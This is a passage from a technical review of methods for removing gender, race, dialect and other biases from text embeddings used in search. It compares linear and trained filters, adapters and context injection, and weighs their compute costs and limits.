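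Fan and colleagues fitted each filter on the same documents that they then clustered or searched. That is realistic for a researcher with a fixed collection, but less so for a search engine that keeps receiving new documents. To check for side effects, they also applied two of the source filters to unrelated legal and news search benchmarks, and no NDCG@10 score fell by more than 0.01. When they instead deleted the first principal component of all the embeddings, which requires no labels, MiniLM's score on questions about consumer contracts fell from 0.656 to below 0.03. This is a surprisingly large effect for one direction out of 384, and Fan and colleagues do not explain it.

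Erasure did not help with English news articles from dozens of outlets. Many of these outlets had only a few articles, too few for a reliable average. Fan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which erasing language information gave mixed results for multilingual search, and suggest that short queries may benefit less than full documents. On 28 tasks that involved matching translated sentences, more than half of the scores changed by less than 0.01, though a few rose by over 0.1.

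### Badly estimated directions and lost gender information

When each document has a reliable label, the bias direction is the difference between the two groups' average embeddings. A short list of word pairs gives a less reliable estimate. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, ran PCA on the differences between the words in gendered pairs and found that the first component accounted for about 48% of the variation, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for over 93%. Subtracting the first component from GloVe, word2vec and FastText vectors reduced direct bias (the average size of neutral words' gender component) almost to zero. This result is almost guaranteed, because direct bias is measured along nearly the same direction that the filter removes.

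WEAT scores, by contrast, fell more slowly as Kresin and colleagues deleted more components, and sometimes rose again. Each further deletion also moved the vectors further from their original positions, and words lost more of their original neighbours. Deleting additional components from the same pairs is therefore a poor way to remove the remaining associations. These components may reflect peculiarities of single pairs, like the second meaning of "grandfather", more than gender.

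Languages with grammatical gender make estimation harder still. The Spanish word for "moon" is feminine and the word for "sun" masculine, which says nothing about women or men. A developer may want to remove this grammatical signal without losing the fact that an "actriz" is a woman. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* reports such an attempt with about 6,000 nouns for inanimate things in each of Spanish and French. It compares three ways to estimate the direction, each followed by ordinary projection. The first column shows how much of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns disappeared, and the second how much of the gap remained between pairs like "actor" and "actriz", where it should remain:

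| Direction | Gap removed, inanimate nouns | Gap kept, occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between group averages | 93% | 82% |
| Weights of a linear classifier (support vector machine) | 77% | 80% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 44% | 87% |

The paper credits the success of the simple difference to averaging, which cancels out noise. Belrose and colleagues' theorem gives a more basic explanation. Projecting out a single direction makes the group averages equal only if that direction is the difference between them. The other two methods instead look for the direction that best detects gender, which was a different direction in the four-text example. Linear discriminant analysis finds the direction that LEACE uses to estimate the attribute, but LEACE then moves the vectors along a different one.

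The sentences around the nouns also affected the estimate. The researchers tried neutral templates and natural Wikipedia sentences and concluded that templates gave the cleaner direction, but their scores are less clear. When they used the simple difference and didn't weight the nouns, templates gave the better balance between the two columns in three of the six combinations of language and encoder, and Wikipedia sentences did in the other three.

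The gap in the occupation pairs shrank in all twelve of those tests, by 8% with the Spanish encoder BETO and up to 27% with the French encoder CamemBERT. Part of that gap is grammatical, so not all of the loss is harmful, but some of it may be. Filters for whole sentences carry the same risk, because Sent-Debias and LEACE have no equivalent of hard debiasing's list of exempt words.

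## Trained filters that remove bias from finished embeddings

A linear filter can hide an attribute from every linear classifier while a small neural network still detects it perfectly. Suppose that biographies of women engineers and male nurses remark that the person is unusual in the job, and that other biographies make no such remark. Each embedding has two numbers. The first is 1 for engineering and −1 for nursing, and the second is 1 if the text contains the remark and −1 if it doesn't:

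| Text | Job | Remark | Job × remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, engineering | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Woman, nursing | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Man, engineering | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Man, nursing | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, and logistic regression gives every text a 50% probability of being about a woman. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man. Computer scientists call this pattern XOR, short for "exclusive or". Neither number reveals anything about gender by itself, but together they determine it. With $a$ for the job and $b$ for the remark, a network needs only two simple units to detect it:

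$$\max(0,\,a+b)+\max(0,\,-a-b)$$

This sum is 2 for both women and 0 for both men.

Real embeddings contain such patterns. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, applied a linear filter to remove gender from GloVe and BERT vectors, but nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender with over 99% accuracy. They then expanded each embedding with new features, such as products of its numbers, and applied a linear filter to the result. In the example, the product of job and remark would become a feature that the filter can delete. A trained network converted the filtered version back into an ordinary embedding. This protected against classifiers that used the same kind of expansion (the same "kernel"), but classifiers with other kernels could still recover gender.

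### FairFil

FairFil, from 2021, was an early attempt to train a neural network as a filter for sentence embeddings. Cheng and colleagues trained it in four steps:

1. A program swaps the gendered words in a training sentence.
2. BERT, whose weights stay fixed, embeds the original and the swapped sentence as $z$ and $z'$.
3. The filter, a single layer with weights $W$ and $b$, turns them into $d=\max(0,Wz+b)$ and $d'=\max(0,Wz'+b)$.
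4. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to lower the loss

$$\mathcal L=-I_{\text{NCE}}(d;d')+\beta\,I_{\text{CLUB}}(d;w)$$

The first term preserves meaning by using InfoNCE to match each sentence with its swapped version within a batch of 128, so the filter learns to keep the content that both versions share. Traces of gender can remain because they do little harm to the matching. To remove them, the second term uses CLUB to reduce the information $d$ contains about $w$, BERT's vector for one of the gendered words in the sentence. The developer can discard CLUB's prediction network after training.

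The method assumes that all of a sentence's gender bias comes from the words on the swap list. It needs no labels for the writer's or subject's gender, but training gives it no direct signal about other clues to gender, such as a sport or a school.

Cheng and colleagues used the same 183,060 sentences as Sent-Debias, which subtracts a bias subspace. They measured bias with six SEAT tests and averaged the effect sizes without their signs. They also fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative (the SST-2 task) and repeated the tests:

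| | Unfiltered | Sent-Debias | FairFil without CLUB | FairFil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect size, original BERT | 0.354 | 0.256 | 0.179 | 0.150 |
| Average effect size, after SST-2 | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.191 | 0.182 |
| Accuracy on SST-2 | 92.7% | 89.1% | 91.7% | 91.6% |

On the original BERT, FairFil reduced all six effect sizes, while Sent-Debias raised one of them from 0.108 to 0.437. Most of FairFil's improvement came from InfoNCE alone. After fine-tuning on film reviews, the averages hide a less favourable result:

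| Association with gender, after SST-2 | Unfiltered | FairFil |
|---|---|---|
| Career or family, tested with names | 0.036 | 0.218 |
| Career or family, tested with words like "woman" | 0.010 | 0.377 |
| Maths or arts, tested with names | 1.153 | 0.099 |
| Maths or arts, tested with words | 0.219 | 0.263 |
| Science or arts, tested with names | 0.222 | 0.005 |
| Science or arts, tested with words | 0.103 | 0.127 |

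The effect size rose on four of the six tests. The average fell only because of the large improvement on the maths and names test, without which it would have risen from 0.118 to 0.198. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on two other tasks, judging grammar and matching questions to answers, and the effect size rose on two tests for each. In total, FairFil increased the effect size in eight of the 18 tests after fine-tuning. This is probably because the filter was trained on the original BERT and stayed fixed while fine-tuning changed the encoder. A developer who updates an encoder should therefore retrain the filter.

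Cheng and colleagues did not test whether a new classifier could still predict gender from the filtered embeddings, which is the main test in later work on nonlinear filters.

### Matching the distributions of the groups

An attribute is undetectable to every classifier, linear or not, if the embeddings of all groups have the same distribution. LEACE makes only the groups' averages equal. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, propose a method called LEOPARD that tries to match the whole distributions. It measures the difference between them with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For embeddings $x,x'$ from one group and $y,y'$ from the other,

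$$\text{MMD}^2=\operatorname{mean}k(x,x')+\operatorname{mean}k(y,y')-2\operatorname{mean}k(x,y),\qquad k(u,v)=e^{-\|u-v\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The kernel $k$ is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as two embeddings move apart, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly. MMD compares the similarity of embeddings within groups to their similarity between groups. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

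In the example of the four biographies, with $2\sigma^2=4$ and each text also compared with itself, the squared MMD is 0.40. Projecting the embeddings onto the diagonal between the two axes lowers it only to 0.35. Keeping the job and deleting the remark lowers it to zero, because each group then has one text at 1 and one at −1. Keeping the remark and deleting the job would also give zero, so the loss can't be used to determine which number is more useful.

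LEOPARD learns a projection $P=UU^\top$, where $U$ has $r$ columns and $r$ is the number of dimensions the developer wants to keep. Its loss is

$$\mathcal L=\gamma\,\|U^\top U-I\|^2+\text{MMD}^2$$

The first term keeps $P$ close to a true projection. Training struggled to remove strong linear signals, so the best version first applies a linear projection based on LEACE. These are some of its results, with a neural network as the attacker:

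| Embeddings | Dimensions kept | Attribute accuracy | Guessing | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe words, gender | 125 | 100% → 51.8% | 50% | Word similarity 0.70 → 0.64 |
| BERT biographies, gender | 150 | 99.4% → 55.9% | 53.5% | Profession 80.0% → 65.5% |
| DeepMoji tweets, race | 15 | 88.0% → 57.2% | 50% | Sentiment 75.8% → 70.2% |

On biographies, KRaM, an earlier method that uses a multi-layer network as its filter, had a similar gender accuracy of 56.4% but a profession accuracy of only 51.4%. On tweets, KRaM was better on both measures, with 53.7% for race and 73.9% for sentiment. A projection can only delete whole directions, so removing an attribute that is spread nonlinearly over many directions also removes a lot of other information.

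Complete erasure requires an MMD of zero over all the texts the filter will ever receive. Training only reduces an estimate of the MMD computed from batches of examples, so it doesn't guarantee that the finished filter achieves complete erasure.

### Gradual erasure with Obliviator

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use a chain of small neural networks instead of one projection. Their measure of dependence is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. For $n$ embeddings $Z$ and their attribute labels $S$, it is

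$$\text{HSIC}(Z,S)=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}$$

$K_{ij}$ is the similarity between embeddings $i$ and $j$, and $L_{ij}$ is the similarity between their labels. The bars mean that each table of similarities has been shifted so that its rows and columns average zero. HSIC is high if texts with the same label tend to have similar embeddings. With suitable kernels, it is zero only when the embeddings and the attribute are independent. If there are two groups of equal size, and $L_{ij}$ is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, HSIC is one eighth of the squared MMD. HSIC would be 0.05 for the four biographies.

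Obliviator therefore pursues much the same goal as density matching, but it adds terms to preserve utility and works in rounds. Each round has two steps. First, a network with one hidden layer learns to turn the current embeddings $X_i$ into new ones, $Z$, by minimising

$$\text{HSIC}(Z,S)-\tau_1\text{HSIC}(Z,X)-\tau_2\text{HSIC}(Z,X_i)-\tau_3\text{HSIC}(Z,Y)$$

$X$ stands for the original embeddings and $Y$ for task labels, such as professions. The last term is optional. In the second step, a program computes the features of $Z$ that are most strongly related to $X$, $X_i$ and $Y$ but have no covariance with the attribute. These features are the input to the next round.

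Akbari and colleagues tried to do everything in one round with a larger network, but leakage stopped falling before it reached the level of guessing. The experiment also showed that testing with a single attacker can miss leakage. Neural networks could only guess the attribute from the new embeddings, while a support vector machine, also a nonlinear classifier, reached about 80% accuracy. The neural networks did about as well once the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, so the information had been present in a form that was hard for them to learn. For the main experiments, the researchers therefore reported the highest accuracy from ten attackers, three neural networks and seven support vector machines.

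They tested Obliviator on the biographies from the LEOPARD tests, which cover 28 professions, and on two sets of tweets labelled by dialect. Leakage came close to the level of random guessing on all three datasets. With a fixed BERT encoder and no task labels, the best earlier method stayed 8 to 12 percentage points above that level.

Measuring leakage and utility after every round gives a curve that shows how much utility is lost as leakage falls. On BERT's embeddings of the biographies, lowering gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds, while lowering it from 60% to chance level took 324 of the total 483 seconds. Embeddings from more capable models kept more of their utility. With DeepSeek-LLM-7B and profession labels, Akbari and colleagues describe the loss of profession accuracy as mild.

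Correlated training data makes erasure much more costly. In another experiment, they varied how strongly dialect and sentiment went together in the tweets. At 80%, for example, four fifths of the happy tweets were in African-American English and four fifths of the sad ones in Standard American English. The last column shows sentiment accuracy once Obliviator had reduced dialect accuracy to 55%:

| Share of the more common dialect in each sentiment | Original sentiment accuracy | After erasure |
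|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

Erasing dialect lowered performance by less than one percentage point with balanced data, but by almost 15 with the most skewed data. A filter fitted to skewed tweets cannot easily separate sentiment from dialect, so it removes much of both. Rebalancing the texts used to fit a filter may therefore matter as much as the choice of filter.

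An HSIC of zero would mean that no classifier could recover the protected attribute from the embeddings, but Obliviator's training may not reach zero. Akbari and colleagues write that a theoretical guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure remains an open problem.

### An encoder and decoder with a conditional guarantee

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, published in October 2026, offer such a guarantee under ideal conditions. They train two small networks on finished embeddings. The first, an encoder $e$, turns an embedding $x$ into a filtered version $z=e(x)$. The second, a decoder $d$, tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$ and the attribute label $c$. The loss is

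$$\mathcal L=\|x-d(e(x),c)\|^2+\lambda\,\text{HSIC}(e(x),c)$$

Because the decoder receives the label separately, $z$ doesn't have to contain it. In the example of the four biographies, the encoder could keep only the job. The decoder would then set the remark equal to the job if the label is "woman" and to the opposite if the label is "man". This would rebuild all four embeddings perfectly, although the job alone carries no information about gender.

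Independence alone ensures that no classifier can predict the attribute from $z$. The new part of the guarantee concerns what $z$ preserves. For any $z$ that is computed from $x$ and independent of $c$, the mutual information with the original embedding is

$$I(x;z)=H(x\mid c)-H(x\mid z,c)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the filter, and perfect reconstruction makes the second term zero. So no other filter that achieves independence could preserve more information about the original embedding.

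The proof assumes that the attribute is independent of the rest of the text's content. This isn't true of real biographies, where, for example, most nurses are women. Simai and colleagues tested the effect with artificial data, gradually strengthening the link between the attribute and one feature of the content. Leakage stayed at chance level, but the filtered embeddings gradually lost the linked feature while keeping the others. The proof also treats embeddings as discrete values and describes the ideal result of training, which actual training may not reach.

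They compared the method with Obliviator on the biographies, at about the same gender accuracy for both. Guessing would give 53.7%:

| Embeddings from | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, new method | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Obliviator's ranges cover versions with and without profession labels, while the new method never uses these labels. The advantage is large, though the Llama result still leaks noticeable gender information. Simai and colleagues attribute the advantage to reconstruction, because HSIC poorly measures how much information an embedding preserves. For instance, shrinking every filtered embedding towards zero lowers HSIC without losing any information. Obliviator rescales its embeddings to avoid that problem,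 but its score still depends on the choice of kernel.

The results on tweets were closer. In predicting whether a tweet mentions another user, the new method only matched the version of Obliviator that uses task labels. One simple attacker, which classifies each tweet by its nearest neighbours, still predicted race with 57.3% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for guessing.

The filter removed most of the dependence, reducing HSIC by a factor of at least 67, but did not achieve the full independence that the guarantee requires. A statistical test detected the remaining dependence directly. On 20 separate samples of 5,000 tweets each, it rejected independence 13 times for one set of tweets and 10 times for the other, when about one false alarm would be expected. With samples of 1,000, it never rejected independence.

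The claim that the method trains faster is less well supported. Simai and colleagues timed it at 549 seconds on BERT embeddings of biographies and estimated that 15 rounds of Obliviator without profession labels would take 1,506 seconds. But Akbari and colleagues had recorded complete erasure with Obliviator on the same kind of embeddings in 483 seconds, on an older graphics card.

Given $z$ and the opposite label, the decoder can also produce an embedding of the same text as if it were about the other gender, without anyone rewriting the text. A classifier trained on the original BERT embeddings assigned over 99% of these converted embeddings to the intended gender.

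### Adding context to the text instead

All these filters need training examples, and most need attribute labels. Uriot (2024), in *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection*, tried a method that needs no training and instead adds a neutral sentence to the text before embedding it. For example, it adds "This person's gender is unknown" after "This person's profession is nurse." An encoder that correctly accounts for the added sentence should place the text equally close to male and female words.

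Uriot tested 19 models, including specialised embedding models and general language models, on 48 occupations, 18 stereotypically female and 30 stereotypically male. Each model's score was the share of occupations whose text lay nearer to words for the stereotypical gender, so 0.5 would mean no bias. Without the neutral sentence, models that ranked higher on a general embedding benchmark tended to be more biased, and many scored above 0.9.

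Once the neutral sentence is added, Uriot reports the larger of this share and the share of occupations nearer to female words. The score fell for nine models, but never below 0.69. For seven others it rose to 1.0. Uriot calls this over-compensation, meaning that the sentence pushed every occupation towards the female words. That explanation doesn't fit all seven, because four of them had scored 0.38 before the addition, which is the score a model gets if all 48 occupations are already nearer to the female words (18 out of 48). The sentence probably changed little for these four.

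Most of the models handled definite statements better. Adding "This person is a woman" moved the occupations towards female words, and "This person is a man" usually moved them towards male ones. Uriot used this to design a search procedure that avoids the neutral sentence. It searches first with a female version of the query and keeps the top $k$ passages. Then it searches with a male version and keeps passages from the top of the new ranking until it has included all those from the first search.

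In a small demonstration with 15 relevant passages, the procedure found all 15 and no irrelevant ones, whereas an ordinary search limited to ten results could find at most ten. The procedure leaves the encoder and the stored document embeddings unchanged, so a company that buys its embeddings could use it immediately. But the company would have to know in advance which bias to expect, and each query would need two searches. One unusually low-ranked passage from the first search could also make the second list very long.

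## What each family costs and which biases it can reach

A developer who debiases a search system pays for training and then for updating the stored document vectors. For a large collection, the update can cost far more than the training.

### Updating ten million stored documents

Take an encoder with 110 million parameters, the size of BERT-base, which produces vectors of 768 numbers. The collection has ten million documents of 512 tokens each. A common rule of thumb counts two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter and token. If the encoder's weights change, the stored vectors no longer match the vectors of new queries, so the developer has to encode every document again:

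$$2\times(1.1\times10^{8})\times512\times10^{7}\approx1.1\times10^{18}\ \text{operations}$$

The rule counts BERT's word table, which needs no multiplication, and leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers. Correcting for both gives about $1.0\times10^{18}$.

A post-hoc filter that multiplies each finished vector by a 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 parameters. Applying it to the whole collection takes

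$$2\times589{,}824\times10^{7}\approx1.2\times10^{13}\ \text{operations}$$

which is about 95,000 times less. On a GPU that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second, encoding everything again takes about three hours and the filter's arithmetic 0.12 seconds. In practice the filter takes longer than that, because the vectors occupy 31 gigabytes (at four bytes per number) and the system has to read and write them all. Either change also means rebuilding any index that speeds up the search.

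Three hours on one GPU is manageable, but a seven-billion-parameter encoder, like those developers now build from language models, would need about 200 hours for the same collection.

Some linear filters don't even need to change the stored vectors. If $P$ deletes a direction by ordinary projection, then for a query $q$ and a document $d$

$$(Pq)\cdot(Pd)=(Pq)\cdot d$$

so filtering the query alone gives the same inner products. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of $Pd$, which the system can store as one extra number per document. FairFil has no such shortcut, because it sets negative numbers to zero after the multiplication.

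### Training time and the search for settings

How much training adds to the total compute depends on the amount of text. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned in one pass over about 43,000 sets of three sentences. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. At 25 tokens per sentence, such a run would take about $2\times10^{15}$ operations for the example encoder, one five-hundredth of the compute needed to encode the collection again. Training and re-encoding would take equal compute for a collection of about 19,000 documents.

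Preparing the data can take more computation than the fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues' published algorithm has a language model rewrite every text in each of ten rounds, for a total of more than 430,000 requests. Yu and colleagues' position-balanced retraining took an average of 1.5 GPU-hours per run, but filtering the 2.9 million generated queries first required about 26 million scores from re-ranking models.

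Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, timed the retraining of BERT-base on Wikipedia text with group words swapped. Akbari and colleagues timed three trained filters on BERT's embeddings of biographies:

| Method | Training time |
|---|---|
| Swapped text, all weights | about 6 hours |
| Swapped text, adapters and similar small modules | 4–5 hours |
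| Obliviator, original BERT | 8 minutes |
| Obliviator, BERT already fine-tuned to predict professions | 73 minutes |
| FaRM, an earlier trained filter | 6–9 minutes |
| KRaM | 38–55 minutes |

The filter times don't include the time taken to embed the biographies. FaRM and KRaM also left gender easier to detect than Obliviator did. The methods ran on different graphics cards, so only large differences in time are meaningful. If the cards ran at their rated power of 280 and 300 watts, retraining all of BERT's weights used about 1.7 kilowatt-hours, and running Obliviator on the original embeddings used 0.04.

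Any method that needs tuning takes more computation than a single run. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys ran 50 trials for each fairness weight of their adversarial model, and Kim and colleagues trained 60 retrievers per bias. A developer can compare the resulting models on a sample of documents and encode the full collection with only the best one. LEACE needs no such search because a formula determines its filter. Obliviator has several weights and a kernel width to set, but Akbari and colleagues used nearly the same values on three datasets, and moderate changes in the kernel width made little difference.

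### Adapters inside a frozen encoder

An adapter is a small trainable module inside an encoder whose own weights stay fixed. Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš (2021), in *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models*, placed one in each of BERT-base's 12 layers. It computes

$$\text{Adapter}(h,r)=U\,g(Dh)+r$$

where $r$ is the output of the layer's last sub-layer and $h$ is the same output after BERT has added the sub-layer's input and rescaled the sum. The matrix $D$ compresses $h$ from 768 numbers to 48, $g$ is a nonlinear function, and $U$ expands the result to 768 again. Because the module adds $r$ back, it only has to learn a correction. The 12 adapters have $12\times2\times768\times48=884{,}736$ weights, 0.8% of the encoder's total.

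Lauscher and colleagues trained the adapters on 105 million sentences, including ordinary text and gender-swapped copies of the sentences that contained a word from a list of 193 gendered pairs. They then tested how much a sentence's similarity to one such as "A nurse is walking" changed when its subject was a man instead of a woman. The average difference fell from 0.313 to 0.121, and the encoder's agreement with human judgements of similarity held steady. Word vectors averaged over all of BERT's layers did less well. Their WEAT effect size went from 0.79, which was not statistically significant, to −0.98, a larger association in the opposite direction.

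Adapters save less training time than their small size suggests. Each training step still runs the whole encoder forwards and passes gradients back through the frozen layers. It skips only computing the gradients for the frozen weights, which is about a third of the arithmetic. This is consistent with the table above, where training time fell from six hours to between four and five. Memory use fell from 19 gigabytes to between 12 and 17. Because the adapters change the encoder's output, the developer still has to encode all ten million documents again.

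The stronger argument for adapters is that a developer can keep the debiasing separate from later training. Lauscher and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on pairs about gender and occupation where the right answer was always "neutral":

| Model | Neutral answers on the bias test | Accuracy on the ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.0% | 84.8% |
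| With debiasing adapters, all weights fine-tuned | 12.7% | 84.1% |
| With debiasing adapters frozen, new task adapters trained | 55.7% | 81.3% |

Fine-tuning all the weights removed most of the debiasing, which Lauscher and colleagues call fairness forgetting. Freezing the debiasing adapters preserved far more of it. However, Lauscher and colleagues did not test task adapters on a BERT without debiasing, so some of the gain may come from training fewer weights on a task that teaches the bias. A related measure on the same test also varied widely between runs.

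Adapters work with other training methods as well. Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, trained one adapter for the task and a separate one against an adversary for each attribute. They then froze the adapters and trained a layer that combines their outputs. With BERT-base this meant 24.8 million trainable weights, compared with 113 million for ordinary adversarial fine-tuning. They used biographies without names or pronouns, and tweets whose race labels came from dialect. For leakage, guessing would give 50%:

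| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender leakage | Hate-speech accuracy | Race leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no adversary | 85.1% | 67.2% | 84.8% | 95.9% |
| All weights, adversary | 84.2% | 58.4% | 84.2% | 73.0% |
| Combined adapters | 84.9% | 58.9% | 84.8% | 73.5% |
| INLP | 66.3% | 50.5% | 71.6% | 69.9% |

The adapters came within 0.6 points of full adversarial fine-tuning on leakage and scored slightly higher on the tasks. INLP, a linear filter that removes directions one at a time, leaked least but lost much more accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues had found that INLP lowered accuracy by less than six points on biographies from the same collection, so the loss depends heavily on the setup.

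Kumar and colleagues want debiasing that can be switched on and off, because a search for "how to become CEO?" should ignore gender, while one for "earliest pregnancy symptoms" may need it. Removing the adapters restores the original model at once. In a retriever, though, the stored documents were encoded with the adapters either on or off, so full switching requires two sets of document vectors, which doubles the storage and the encoding.

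### The price of each further bias

Developers rarely want to correct only one bias. The table gives the main requirements for an encoder of BERT-base's size:

| Family | Weights to train | Data and labels | Access needed | For each further bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped text | 110 million | Word pairs, ordinary text | Encoder weights | A new word list and more copies |
| Rebalanced pairs | Up to 110 million | Queries and documents sorted by the feature | Encoder weights | Examples of every new combination |
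| Debiasing loss | 110 million, often plus a second network | Attribute labels or swapped sentences | Encoder weights | Another loss and another weight to tune |
| Adapters | 0.3–25 million | Same as the method that trains them | Encoder weights | One module, perhaps a new combining layer |
| Linear filter | None by gradual training; a formula or simple classifiers | Attribute labels or word pairs | Finished vectors | More labels and a new fit |
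| Trained filter | 0.6 million for FairFil | Swapped sentences or attribute labels | Finished vectors | More labels or word pairs and new training |

A developer who knows all the biases in advance can often correct them in one training run and encode the collection once. If the biases are discovered one at a time, each correction takes another $10^{18}$ operations with any of the first four families. A filter takes only about $10^{13}$, and a developer who keeps the original vectors can refit it from scratch each time.

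The number of possible swapped versions of a text grows quickly with the number of groups. If a list covers three religions and a sentence mentions two of them, there are six ways to assign the groups, five of them new. Xie and Lukasiewicz sampled two new versions per sentence. Within a sentence, their procedure replaces each group consistently, so "church" and "Bible" never become words for different religions, and it never merges two groups into one.

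Separate modules make it easier to extend debiasing to more biases. *MAFIA* (2024) trains one adapter per bias on swapped text and then combines the adapters. *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks* (Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) learns a separate debiasing subnetwork for each attribute, and a developer can apply one or several of them.

### Word pairs, labels and control of the training pairs

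Each method works only on biases for which the developer can supply the inputs it needs. Swapping needs words with counterparts in the other group, which are more common for gender than for religion. Dialect can't be reduced to a short list of word pairs because it shows in spelling and grammar throughout a text. Adversaries, LEACE and Obliviator need labels instead, so they can handle dialect, source or language as easily as gender. Rebalancing training pairs requires neither word counterparts nor labels, but the developer must be able to choose which documents count as right answers.

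Xie and Lukasiewicz's results show how much the word list matters. They retrained BERT on swapped text for three biases, using adapters. For race and religion the small adapters that had worked for gender were not enough, so they enlarged them, to about seven million weights for religion. These are the stereotype scores, with 50 as the ideal:

| Bias | CrowS-Pairs, before → after | StereoSet, before → after |
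|---|---|---|
| Gender | 57.3 → 51.7 | 60.3 → 56.0 |
| Race | 62.3 → 57.2 | 57.0 → 59.1 |
| Religion | 62.9 → 68.0 | 59.7 → 58.9 |

Retraining all the weights gave similarly mixed results for race and raised both scores for religion. Xie and Lukasiewicz suggest that the word lists for race and religion were too short and contained too many ambiguous words. The religion part of CrowS-Pairs has only 105 examples, so a change of five points is about five examples. Sent-Debias, the linear filter built from swapped sentences, did no better on religion. BERT scored 63.8 with it, and GPT-2 went from 62.9 to 35.2, which is further from 50.

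A word list in one language can also reduce bias in others. Lauscher and colleagues trained adapters for multilingual BERT on English text alone. A measure of gender bias in occupations fell from 0.81 to 0.30 in English and from 1.10 to 0.67 in German.

In the next table, "test" means that at least one experiment measured the effect, and "reduced" does not mean removed. "Argument" marks a conclusion that rests only on what the method needs:

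| Bias | Swapped text | Rebalanced pairs | Debiasing loss | Linear filter | Trained filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Test: reduced | Test: reduced or reversed | Test: reduced | Test: reduced | Test: reduced |
| Race or dialect | Test: mixed | Argument: possible | Test: reduced | Test: reduced with labels, mixed with word lists | Test: reduced |
| Religion | Test: mostly failed | Argument: possible | Argument: possible | Test: mixed | Argument: possible |
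| Political leaning | Argument: unsuitable | Test: reduced or reversed | Argument: possible | Argument: possible | Argument: possible |
| Publication type | Argument: unsuitable | Argument: possible | Argument: possible | Test: reduced | Argument: possible |
| Human or machine author | Argument: unsuitable | Test: mixed | Argument: possible | Argument: possible | Argument: possible |
| Language | Argument: unsuitable | Argument: possible | Argument: possible | Test: reduced | Argument: possible |
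| Position of the answer | Argument: unsuitable | Test: reduced | Argument: possible | Argument: impossible in general | Argument: impossible in general |

The tests for religion are all weak. The tests of swapped text measure word probabilities. The encouraging results for linear filters come from Manzini and colleagues' word vectors and rely on a score that doesn't compare religions with each other. Cheng and colleagues define FairFil for several religions but report results only for gender. Deng and colleagues likewise leave race and age to future work.

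Bias by publication type or language is easier to address than bias by religion, although it gets less attention in debiasing research. An archive usually records the type and language of every document, so no extra labelling is needed. Labelling the religion that a text concerns requires human judgement or a classifier with its own biases.

### Why a filter cannot restore the end of a document

Label-based methods do not suit position bias, because where the answer appears in a document depends on the query. The same article can answer one query at the beginning and another at the end, so the document has no fixed position label to give an adversary or LEACE. A fine-tuning loss could plausibly penalise changes in a document's embedding when its sections are reordered. This would need only reordered copies of documents, but it would also penalise the encoding of order where order matters.

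A filter faces a more basic obstacle. It receives only the finished vector, so if an encoder $E$ gives two documents the same vector, every filter $g$ must do so too:

$$E(x_1)=E(x_2)\;\Rightarrow\;g(E(x_1))=g(E(x_2))$$

The clearest case is a document longer than the encoder's input limit. BERT-base accepts at most 512 tokens, roughly 2,000 to 2,500 characters of English, while the longest articles in Yu and colleagues' training data had 4,096 to 8,192 characters. If two such articles differ only after the limit, they get identical vectors.

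More often the ending leaves a faint trace, and strengthening it may seem possible. Suppose an embedding has one number for tax and one for sport, and the encoder gives the first half of a document a weight of 0.9 and the second half 0.1:

| Document | First half | Second half | Encoder's vector | Vector with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, then sport | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
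| Mostly tax throughout | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) |

The filter would have to change (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) for one document and leave it unchanged for the other. It could do this only if the encoder represented early and late content separately, for example in different dimensions, which ordinary training doesn't require.

A filter can erase language or gender because that information is already in the vector and the filter only has to remove it. Correcting position bias means adding information to the vector, which has to happen while the encoder still has the separate tokens. Attention calibration does this without training, but it changes the document vectors, so the ten million documents would still have to be re-encoded.

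## Whether the targeted bias is gone after debiasing

A method can lower a bias score without removing much of the bias, because each score covers only some of the ways vectors can encode it. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two methods for removing gender from word vectors and concluded that both mostly hid it.

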